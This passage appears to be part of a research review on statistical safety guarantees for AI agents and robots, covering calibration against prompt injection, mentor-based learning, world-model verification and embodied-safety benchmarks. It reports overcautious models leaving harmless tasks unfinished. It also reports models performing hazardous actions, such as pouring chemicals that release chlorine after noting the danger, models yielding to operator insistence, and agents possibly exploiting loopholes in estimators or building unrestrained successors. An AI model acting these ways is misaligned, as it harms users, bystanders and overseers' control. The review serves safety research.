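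This dilution also appeared in practice. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, Rahman and colleagues set a 10% overall limit for an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The overall violation rate was 2.9%, yet the controller let through 100% of the attacked target fields. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, under the same overall limit, violations occurred in 10.5% of target fields.

Rahman and colleagues solve this by calibrating each role separately, using only fields of that role, with its own threshold and limit. This reduced the violation rate for targets to zero in both tests. They pool credentials and other roles that are too rare for a separate 1% limit with targets and commands. Pooling brings back the dilution, so the guarantee provides little assurance about credentials alone.

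Across six models on recorded episodes, attackers got a high-risk field through in 39.7% of attacked episodes without a defence and in none with role-based control. The protection again reduced usefulness. Task success fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected flagged calls, and to 25.2% when it replaced flagged values with trusted ones.

Measuring violations separately for each role still averages attacked fields with unattacked ones. The violation rate for a role equals the share of its fields under attack multiplied by the share of those attacks that succeed. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of target fields, so a low violation rate meant few attacks succeeded. If attackers reached only 1% of target fields in real use, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which bounds the success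 rate of attacks however common they are. An organisation with a realistic mix of safe and attacked episodes would have good reason to do the same, though it would need enough examples of attacks.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

The methods so far don't change the agent's behaviour until a gate intervenes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts how often the agent chooses each action. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The user starts with a policy whose risk they already accept, and a developer then trains a new one that performs better but may be less safe. The method determines how far the agent may move from the old policy towards the new one.

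It does so by capping the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. For example, suppose the safe policy chooses three actions with probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Setting β = 2 caps the third action at 0.04 and leaves the other two unchanged. Rescaling 0.20, 0.30 and 0.04 then gives about 0.37, 0.56 and 0.07. The new policy would take the third action half the time, but the capped agent takes it only about 7% of the time, because the safe policy rarely chose it.

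The method chooses β using data from actions the agent has already taken. If a candidate policy would choose an action three times as often as the policy that produced the data, the loss from that action counts three times as much. The method starts from a very small β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises β until the weighted loss, plus an allowance for the unknown next action, would exceed α. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is then at most α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε, where ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one data point is replaced.

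In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial task that imitates the design of biological molecules, and infeasible sequences received a loss of 1. Without control, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit, and with moderate limits (above 0.6) the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Limits this high would be unacceptable for serious harm, so the experiment is better evidence that the control mechanism works than that it provides adequate safety.

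The approach is attractive for safety because it can collect data without letting the new policy cause unrestrained harm. But it requires an existing policy with acceptable risk, and action probabilities that can be computed or at least estimated. For an agent with capabilities that no earlier system had, the only safe policy available may be one that does very little.

### How long until an unsafe output

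A low harm rate per response can also be falsely reassuring when people use a model many times. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a lower bound on the number of responses a model generates to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For each new prompt, the method calculates a number L such that the first unsafe response comes at position L or later with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

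If each response to a prompt were independently unsafe with probability 0.001, the correct 90% lower bound on when the first unsafe response appears would be the 106th attempt, because the chance of 105 safe responses in a row is just over 90%. In practice nobody knows that probability, and ten trial responses would almost certainly all be safe. Davidov and colleagues therefore borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that accounts for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Similarly, if ten attempts at a prompt produce no unsafe response, we know only that the first one would come after the tenth.

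The method trains a model to predict when the first unsafe response will appear. Before sampling, it then chooses how many responses to generate for each calibration prompt. Some prompts get none, and the others are given more weight to compensate. The method uses these results to adjust its predictions until, by its estimate, the first unsafe response comes earlier than predicted for at most 10% of prompts. The guarantee allows responses to the same prompt to depend on one another, as they do when an attacker keeps revising a request. It holds with high probability over the calibration data, up to an error term that shrinks as the data grow.

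Davidov and colleagues tested this on 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for provoking toxic text. They generated about 30 million responses with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every sampling budget they tried. They warn that this guarantee, too, is only marginal, meaning it holds on average across prompts, so it may fail for a group of prompts that a company selects for their high bounds.

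### What a bound on harm still assumes

Someone has to list the harms before calibration. CARB's guarantee covers only the events in its ledger, so an agent could cause other damage without affecting the figure. Yu and colleagues did not check the ledger against human judgement, and they note that it may miss private data the agent has paraphrased. Role-based control is narrower still because it covers only changes to field values, and an agent could also choose the wrong tool, omit a necessary action or do things in the wrong order. In the toxicity experiment, the bound applies to what the classifier labels toxic, which may differ from what people consider toxic.

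These methods also need a detector. Errors in the score that the gate uses mostly make the agent less useful, because calibration compensates with a stricter threshold. Errors in the harm labels undermine the guarantee, because calibration then bounds the wrong quantity. Rahman and colleagues tested the scoring problem with attacks that left no exact copy of the attacker's text. The probability that their detector ranked a violation above a harmless field fell from 0.76 to 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. After recalibration, the violation rate for target fields was only 0.04%, but the system altered or blocked 84% of harmless fields. With a single threshold kept from the earlier attacks, the violation rate for target fields averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case.

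That failure comes from the remaining assumption, that new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. Attackers have an incentive to make their attacks differ from past ones. Li found that when a classifier calibrated on one network's traffic was used on another's, its prediction sets missed the correct label every time, even where its top guess was right in 78% of cases. Nearly all the sets were empty, which at least gives an operator a visible warning. Even a well-meant change to the gate can make the logged episodes unrepresentative. If the gate warned the agent and let it try again, the agent would behave differently than it did in the logs, and CARB would need new episodes collected with those warnings in place.

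Several extensions weaken the exchangeability assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* extends the method to non-exchangeable data by weighting the calibration cases. Rahman and colleagues give a bound of α plus the distance between the old and new distributions, which helps only if someone can measure that distance. For models that keep learning after deployment, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, point out that existing online methods bound only long-run averages, so a system could do much of its harm early and still meet the bound. Their method tracks the error rate among the cases where the model acts, with a guarantee designed to hold at every moment during deployment. They developed it for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can verify, and many harms can't be checked that way.

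## The case for guarantees that do not rest on sampled tasks

Conformal guarantees, whether they bound missed plans or harm, assume that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. CARB also needs logs of episodes in which the agent was free to do damage. Some researchers think that capable agents will keep encountering situations unlike any in the sample, and that some mistakes are too harmful to allow for the sake of collecting data. A surgical robot will eventually encounter anatomy that no calibration set contained, and it can't be allowed to learn which cuts are fatal by making them. These researchers want guarantees that rely on something other than sampled tasks, such as a supervisor who knows what is safe or an explicit model of the world.

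### Multiplying the chances of survival

The supervisor is central to a model proposed by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. An agent acts for T steps. At each step t it observes an input x_t, then either takes an action y_t or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product

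μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

This follows from the chain rule of probability, so the steps don't have to be independent. The inputs don't have to come from a fixed distribution either. In the hardest version, an adversary picks each input after seeing everything the agent has done. The agent learns only from the mentor. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

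To see why the product matters, suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 0.99 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The average of these probabilities is 0.99, but their product is about 0.37. Now suppose 99 steps are safe and one is certain to end in catastrophe. The average is still 0.99, but the product is zero. A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so safe steps cannot make up for a dangerous one as they can in an average.

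Averages also mislead over long periods. Suppose the risk per step is 1/√T for a run of T steps, which is 10% for 100 steps and 1% for 10,000. The average risk falls tenfold, yet the chance of surviving the whole run drops from about 1 in 38,000 to practically zero. This agent would still meet the standard used in most theory of online learning, in which an agent learns while it acts, because that standard requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero.

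Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's, on the same inputs. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.96, the regret is 0.03. They want both the total regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as T grows. The agent would then be almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

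### When an agent can stop asking

An agent that can't carry knowledge from one input to another has to ask every time. The model therefore assumes "local generalisation": for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, mentor's action for x) − μ_t(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

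Even so, the first theorem shows that the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 for any algorithm that queries the mentor on a vanishing share of steps. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. Exchangeable tasks don't prevent this, because the result holds even when the inputs are independent draws from a uniform distribution and the agent knows them all in advance.

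The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe that peaks in the middle of the section. An agent that queries one section learns nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. An agent that makes 1,000 queries learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong on roughly 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

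This construction needs a mentor whose behaviour can be arbitrarily irregular. The positive result rules that out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of limited complexity that the agent knows. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Inputs may then come from a different distribution at every step, as long as none is too concentrated. The other version requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, and allows an adversary to choose every input.

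The algorithm has two parts. The first, a standard method called Hedge, keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. At other steps it draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action. The second part checks whether the mentor chose the same action for a nearby input in an earlier query. If not, the agent asks the mentor.

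Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can cost. With a tuning parameter ε and inputs described by n numbers, the agent makes about Tε mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds at most L × ε^(1/n) to the risk. Choosing ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)) gives, up to the same factors,

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and number of queries ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

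Both the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero, but much more slowly when n is larger. With a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and queries on 10% of steps for n = 1, compared with a regret of 0.52 and queries on 72% of steps for n = 10. A robot's situation takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem shows that safe self-sufficiency is possible in principle but doesn't give a useful figure for a real system.

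### Actions with lasting consequences

This model measures only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, so an agent that achieved nothing else could have a perfect record. It also compares the agent and mentor on the same inputs, even if the mentor would never have ended up in those situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both limitations. Its agent seeks reward in a world where each action affects which state comes next, some states have no way out, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

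In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so an agent without help can only guess. Under some earlier definitions of regret, an agent that ended up in Hell would count as successful because all its later actions are equally good. A newer definition compares the agent's rewards with those of a mentor on a separate run from the same start, so an agent in Hell falls further behind at every step.

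The proof starts with an algorithm that learns well when someone always reveals the right action. Occasional random queries can replace this constant feedback, and adding requests for help in unfamiliar states then produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Finally, if an algorithm has this guarantee for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, it also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor, because it tends to stay in the kinds of states the mentor would reach. Its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its bound on added catastrophic risk. Both this shortfall and the number of queries grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their averages per step go to zero.

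Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. When n is large, its bounds are barely better than asking at every step. The algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations. This is a demanding replacement for exchangeability, since the agent may meet new kinds of task but must always recognise that they are new.

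### Absent and mistaken mentors

Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so a zero-regret agent whose mentor has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe has a 5% chance too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to give up the application. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an existing AI agent could serve as the mentor if people trust it to be safe, even if it is mediocre. But the mentor must be competent at the task, so an agent learning surgery needs a surgeon.

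A mentor can't supervise every machine, and some decisions must be made immediately. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works on familiar inputs, and its reward can worsen only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

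Two results show the limits of this approach. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If all inputs are very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because the agent can't find out whether acting would help without risking disaster. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on anything beyond a chosen distance from familiar inputs. On closer inputs, it tries the policy, and it stops doing so in regions where the results are clearly bad. Its average regret goes to zero without a mentor, but the proof requires independent inputs from one fixed distribution, so the guarantee still depends on the assumption about sampled tasks.

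### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A safety guarantee could also rest on an explicit account of how the world works instead of on sampled tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such guarantees from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

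For the kitchen robot, the world model would cover what happens when objects of different materials go into a microwave, the specification would forbid fires, and the verifier would reject any plan it couldn't show to be safe. A conformal threshold allows the robot to microwave a metal bowl if the language model is confident enough that the user wants this. The verifier would block that plan even if no calibration task had involved a metal bowl, provided the world model contained the relevant facts about metal.

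Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't guarantee safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. A million miles of safe driving suggest that an autonomous car has a low failure rate, but only under the same conditions. The estimate may stop being valid if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

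The world model may be wrong, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the guarantee can include this uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 0.37, so a long-running agent needs an extremely accurate model. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and estimating it from past predictions again assumes that the future will resemble the past.

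They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the model inside such a system might be impossible for humans to inspect. They concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and interpretable. They propose specifying a range of things people might do and verifying safety for each. This avoids the need to predict people exactly, but if the range is wide, the verifier may be able to approve very few plans.

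Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then monitor those assumptions during operation and disable the system when a prediction fails. Switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous, so such a system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state.

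### Bounding harm across many theories

A system can also protect itself against a wrong model by considering many models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' predictions can hide a danger that only the correct member sees. Acting on the most pessimistic prediction is safe, but it lets any far-fetched theory block every action. The paper therefore uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that remain credible.

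The method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. Suppose five theories have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With α = 0.05, the method keeps the first three, because the ratio is about 0.11 for the third (0.10/0.95) and about 0.04 for the fourth (0.04/0.99). If the third theory gives an action a 20% chance of causing harm and all the others give it 0.2%, the weighted average is about 2.2%, while the cautious prediction, which is the highest among the theories kept, is 20%. A rule that rejects actions above 5% would allow the action if it used the average but block it if it used the cautious prediction.

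For any chosen δ, if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm according to the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) among the theories kept

This guarantee holds for every step and action at once, even if the data aren't exchangeable. The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never drops below δ times its prior value. It then always exceeds α, so the true theory stays in the set. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler rule works after enough observations. It uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm.

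Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated "exploding bandit". An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an unusually high reward triggers an explosion that ends the episode. The setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety. With a small α, the cautious rule prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the rule performed much like simple averaging.

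With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% formal guarantee requires α below 0.00005. Even having the true theory isn't enough if the limit applies to single steps. A guardrail given the true theory still led to many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per step. Twenty-five steps at exactly that risk would lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

The bound also requires the true theory to have had some prior probability. If nobody included that theory, the bound can fail no matter how much data arrives. Ordinary updating only shifts belief among the theories that were included, and all of them may underestimate the same danger. In practice, a neural network would probably have to estimate these probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might then learn to find loopholes in the estimator.

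### Harms that nobody listed

A proof covers only what the specification forbids. If the specification forbids only fires and injuries, a robot that clears the counter by throwing away someone's legal papers still complies. CARB's ledger of harmful events has the same weakness. Powerful optimisation makes the weakness worse, because a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system searches for ways to satisfy it.

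Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing specifications is hard for open-ended systems, but reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Specifications are easier to write for narrow tasks, such as ensuring that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens. AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict, and regulators and the public could examine the result. These measures would catch many omissions, but people can list only the harms that they or their tools identify.

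The approach of Bengio and colleagues doesn't require a written list of harms, since theories can differ about what counts as harm. It does require data about harm, which can be misleading. One theory may predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the system records harm. The two theories make identical predictions while the records are accurate, so the evidence can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both usually stay in the set. If the theory about real harm treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system can then avoid tampering before it happens.

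Other researchers have tried to prevent harms without specifying what they are. In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a pessimistic agent can defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a simpler design. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new, and its prior still allows for a large loss.

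The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects from the future falls to −1 or below. If it gives probability p to receiving −L forever, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover. The agent's prior covers every computable environment, including ones where a particular new event is followed by permanent ruin, and it gives more weight to simple events. If a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for a fixed constant C, the agent never causes that event on its own initiative until a mentor has done so, even if nobody knows in advance that the event is harmful.

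This protection limits what the agent can achieve. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious. The agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, so it may never achieve things that its mentors can't. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined. The safety guarantee doesn't require the true environment to be in the prior, unlike the Bayesian bounds and the separate proof that the agent learns to perform about as well as its mentors. But safety still depends on mentors who never cause the harmful event themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

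## Does covering the correct plan prevent harmful actions?

A safety case needs to show that the robot does no harm, but a coverage guarantee only concerns whether the prediction set contains the correct plan. Harm can occur even when the set contains that plan. If the kitchen robot's set includes both the plastic bowl and the metal one, a distracted user may pick the metal one and the microwave may catch fire. Coverage can also fail without anyone being hurt, as when the robot misses the correct plan and drops a drinks can into the landfill bin.

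### An inequality for harm

When a task ends in harm, the set either contained the correct plan or missed it, so

P(harm) = P(harm and missed) + P(harm and covered)

The first term can't exceed the probability of a miss, which the guarantee limits to ε. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(harm and covered)

Calibrating for coverage does not limit how often a robot causes harm when its set contains the correct plan. Suppose ε = 0.15 and a robot attempts 1,000 tasks. Its set misses the correct plan on 150 of them, and 10 of those tasks cause harm. The set contains the correct plan on the other 850, but 34 of those tasks cause harm anyway. The harm rate is 4.4%, and more than three-quarters of the harmful tasks are ones where the set contained the correct plan. An engineer who knew only the coverage figure could not rule out any harm rate, even 100%.

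The guarantee counts every miss equally, regardless of severity, so the misses may include the worst outcomes. Covered tasks can also lead to harm in three ways. The set may contain an unsafe option beside the correct one, and the person may choose it. The plan the user wants may itself be unsafe. Or the robot may choose a sound plan and carry it out badly.

The second term is zero if the robot's action is harmless whenever the set contains the correct plan. This holds if the correct plan is always safe, the person never picks an unsafe option, and the robot does no damage while carrying out the plan. Ren and colleagues assume accurate answers from the person and successful execution, but they define the correct plan by the user's goal, which need not be safe. Even if all three conditions held, an ε of 0.15 would allow harm on 15% of tasks.

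### Measuring coverage and unsafe actions together

The most direct measurement is in *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024), which added trays, pans, electronic devices, an oven and a deep fryer to KnowNo's kitchen so that more instructions had a dangerous interpretation. For example, when the counter holds a metal tray and a plastic one, "Place the tray in the oven" could mean the plastic one. Calibration used 400 tasks and testing used 200, with a target success rate of 85%. The main results use OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

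A task counts as a success if the planner's set includes the plan the user intended. The unsafe rate is the share of tasks on which the planner is certain of a single option and that option is unsafe, so the robot would carry it out without asking the user. The unsafe contamination rate is the share of prediction sets that include a potentially unsafe option, whether or not the robot asks.

The paper's own method, introspective planning, has the model consult a knowledge base of 400 solved tasks before it chooses. People supplied the valid options for each task, and the model explained why they were valid. For a new task, the program retrieves the three most similar examples. Retrieval-Q-CoT, a baseline, also retrieves worked examples, but the model wrote their reasoning without human answers, and some of it was misleading. Another baseline, Prompt Set, asks the model to list the plausible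 options.

| Method | Conformal threshold | Success rate | Help rate | Sets with an unsafe option | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Yes | 84.5% | 77.5% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Introspective planning | Yes | 87.5% | 63.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Introspective planning | No | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | No | 88.0% | 65.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Set | No | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

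Retrieval-Q-CoT included the intended plan more often than KnowNo did, but its unsafe rate was four times as high (8 of 200 tasks versus 2 of 200). Choosing between them on success rate alone would have favored the planner with the higher unsafe rate. With so few unsafe cases, however, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten if both planners were equally prone to unsafe actions. The results illustrate that a planner can succeed more often and still be less safe, but they are weak evidence of how much these two planners differ.

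The results also offer some support for calibration. KnowNo produced 14 sets with an unsafe option, and the robot would have acted alone on only 2 of them and asked a person about the other 12. Retrieval-Q-CoT produced 9 such sets, and the robot would have acted alone on 8. Because the conformal threshold turned most of the dangerous cases into questions, the outcome depends on the person's answers. If the person had picked the unsafe option all 12 times, 7% of tasks would have led to an unsafe choice, and KnowNo's success rate would still have been 84.5%.

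Liang and colleagues also tested the planners on safety-critical scenarios alone. Some of these instructions are ambiguous until safety is considered, some have several safe interpretations, and others are plainly dangerous, such as an order to put a metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo's success rate was 83.0%, close to the target, although marginal coverage does not guarantee this for a subset of scenarios. However, 64.0% of its sets contained an unsafe option. Retrieval-Q-CoT had a success rate of 55.0%, and 40.0% of its sets contained an unsafe option. For introspective planning without a conformal threshold, the figures were 93.0% and 6.0%. The appendix with these results does not report unsafe rates, so we cannot tell from it how often the robot would have acted on an unsafe option alone.

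KnowNo's two percentages add up to 147%, so at least 47% of its sets contained both the intended plan and an unsafe option. If people chose the unsafe option in one of every twenty such cases, they would choose unsafely in more than 2% of these tasks even though the set covered the correct plan.

### How well people choose from a set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) gives some reason to expect people to choose well. It describes an experiment with 450 paid participants on three classification tasks. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw fixed-length shortlists with the same coverage. The fixed-length shortlists were mostly better than no shortlist.

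A prediction set does not show which of its options are more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, or which are dangerous. A robot that asks "the plastic bowl or the metal bowl?" therefore presents the two as equals. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require people to choose from the set, and notes that someone may then fail on a case they would have got right alone. It uses conformal risk control to limit how often this happens, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. KnowNo is less restrictive because the person can halt the robot.

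Frequent questions may also make people less attentive. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, and the company suggests that manual review can become habitual. Most of those requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so we can't infer from this figure how many dangerous ones people approve. Still, KnowNo asked for help on 78% of the safety-critical tasks, often enough that a person might stop reading the options closely.

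### When the user wants something unsafe

A careful, honest answer can also lead to harm if the user hasn't noticed a danger. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) presents a benchmark of eleven such tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a household kitchen, each combining an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs to be kept cold in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is only for reagents. In another, the operator asks it to light a candle just below a cotton curtain. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

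Every task comes in six settings, and in each of them the model's input includes the information that reveals the hazard:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and answers in a chat what an imagined robot should do.
2. The chat is the same, but the model is told that it is the robot.
3. An image replaces the description.
4. The model writes a complete plan as a list of robot commands.
5. The model issues one command at a time and reads a text report of the result.
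6. The model issues one command at a time to a simulated robot arm and sees camera images.

If the model declines, a scripted operator insists up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Alt ran six models ten times on each task in each setting. The unsafe-action rate is the share of these runs in which the model carried out the hazardous action at any point, including after the operator insisted. A language model judged the answers in the chat settings, where nothing moves, and a program checked the simulator's state in the last two settings.

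Across the six models, the unsafe-action rate rose from 14% in the first setting to 47% with the simulated arm. It rose in all eleven tasks, but the three open-weight models account for the increase.

| Model | Open weights | Unsafe actions in chat | Unsafe actions with simulated arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 42% | 90% |
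| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | 25% | 23% |

Across all settings, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe runs, but in only 55% of the unsafe runs where they issued commands one at a time. In one run with the simulated arm, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised that the two liquids it was about to mix would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour anyway and mention the gas in its final report.

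Asking the operator would not have prevented this kind of harm, because the operator wanted the action done. When a model first declined, it later gave way to the operator in 10% of runs in the two chat settings and 22% of runs where it issued commands one at a time. About three-quarters of reversals followed the operator's first reply, a mild reassurance such as "the fridge is fine". Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original instruction in only 2 of its 220 command-by-command runs, but gave way in 54 others. The two GPT models never gave way in the 1,131 runs where the operator insisted, but they were also overcautious, leaving 20% and 28% of harmless control tasks unfinished in the same settings.

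SayDo is relevant to the second term of the inequality, but it doesn't measure coverage because none of these models had a conformal threshold. If the operator's wish counts as the correct plan during calibration, a set that contains only "put the culture in the fridge" covers that plan, and the robot does harm by obeying. The size of the second term also depends on the test setting. An engineer who tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only in chat would have expected unsafe actions on 2% of these tasks, when the actual rate was 80%.

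Closed models may not be safe in this respect. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 19% when they controlled a simulated arm from camera images. Six of them also controlled a physical robot in the same way, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the robot.

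The results may differ from SayDo's partly because these models had to recognise the objects from images, whereas SayDo supplies readable labels and laboratory records. But poor recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the models still refused only 18% of the simulated trials when Sun and colleagues told them what the objects were. In the 174 burner trials where a model complied, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cite these dangers in text.

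### Safe plans carried out badly

In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, and that gap includes only visible failures. A robot can also complete a task but cause damage along the way, which *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls "unsafe success". In one scenario, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate with a bottle resting on the can. If the robot simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but a conventional test records a success because the can reached the plate.

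Such cases are common in simulation. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports that between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successful runs violated the safety specification. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), GPT-4o reached the goal of a five-step heating task in 48% of runs, but none of those runs satisfied the safety condition, which required a suitable container.

A coverage guarantee over plans can't detect these failures if the options are as coarse as "put the can on the plate", which is correct whether or not the robot moves the bottle first. More detailed options would help with the order of steps, but a robot can still knock something over while following a detailed plan.

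### Can the labels include safety?

A supporter of coverage could reply that the engineer chooses the labels and can define the correct plan as one that is both wanted and safe. A dangerous plan would then never be correct, even if someone wanted it. If none of the listed plans were safe, the correct answer would be "an option not listed here". This is a sensible precaution, and it prevents a fire from being counted as a success.

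Liang and colleagues already label their tasks this way, with people selecting plans that are both safe and compliant. Even so, 64% of KnowNo's sets in the safety-critical scenarios contained an unsafe option. Coverage requires the set to include the labeled option but does not require it to exclude any other option.

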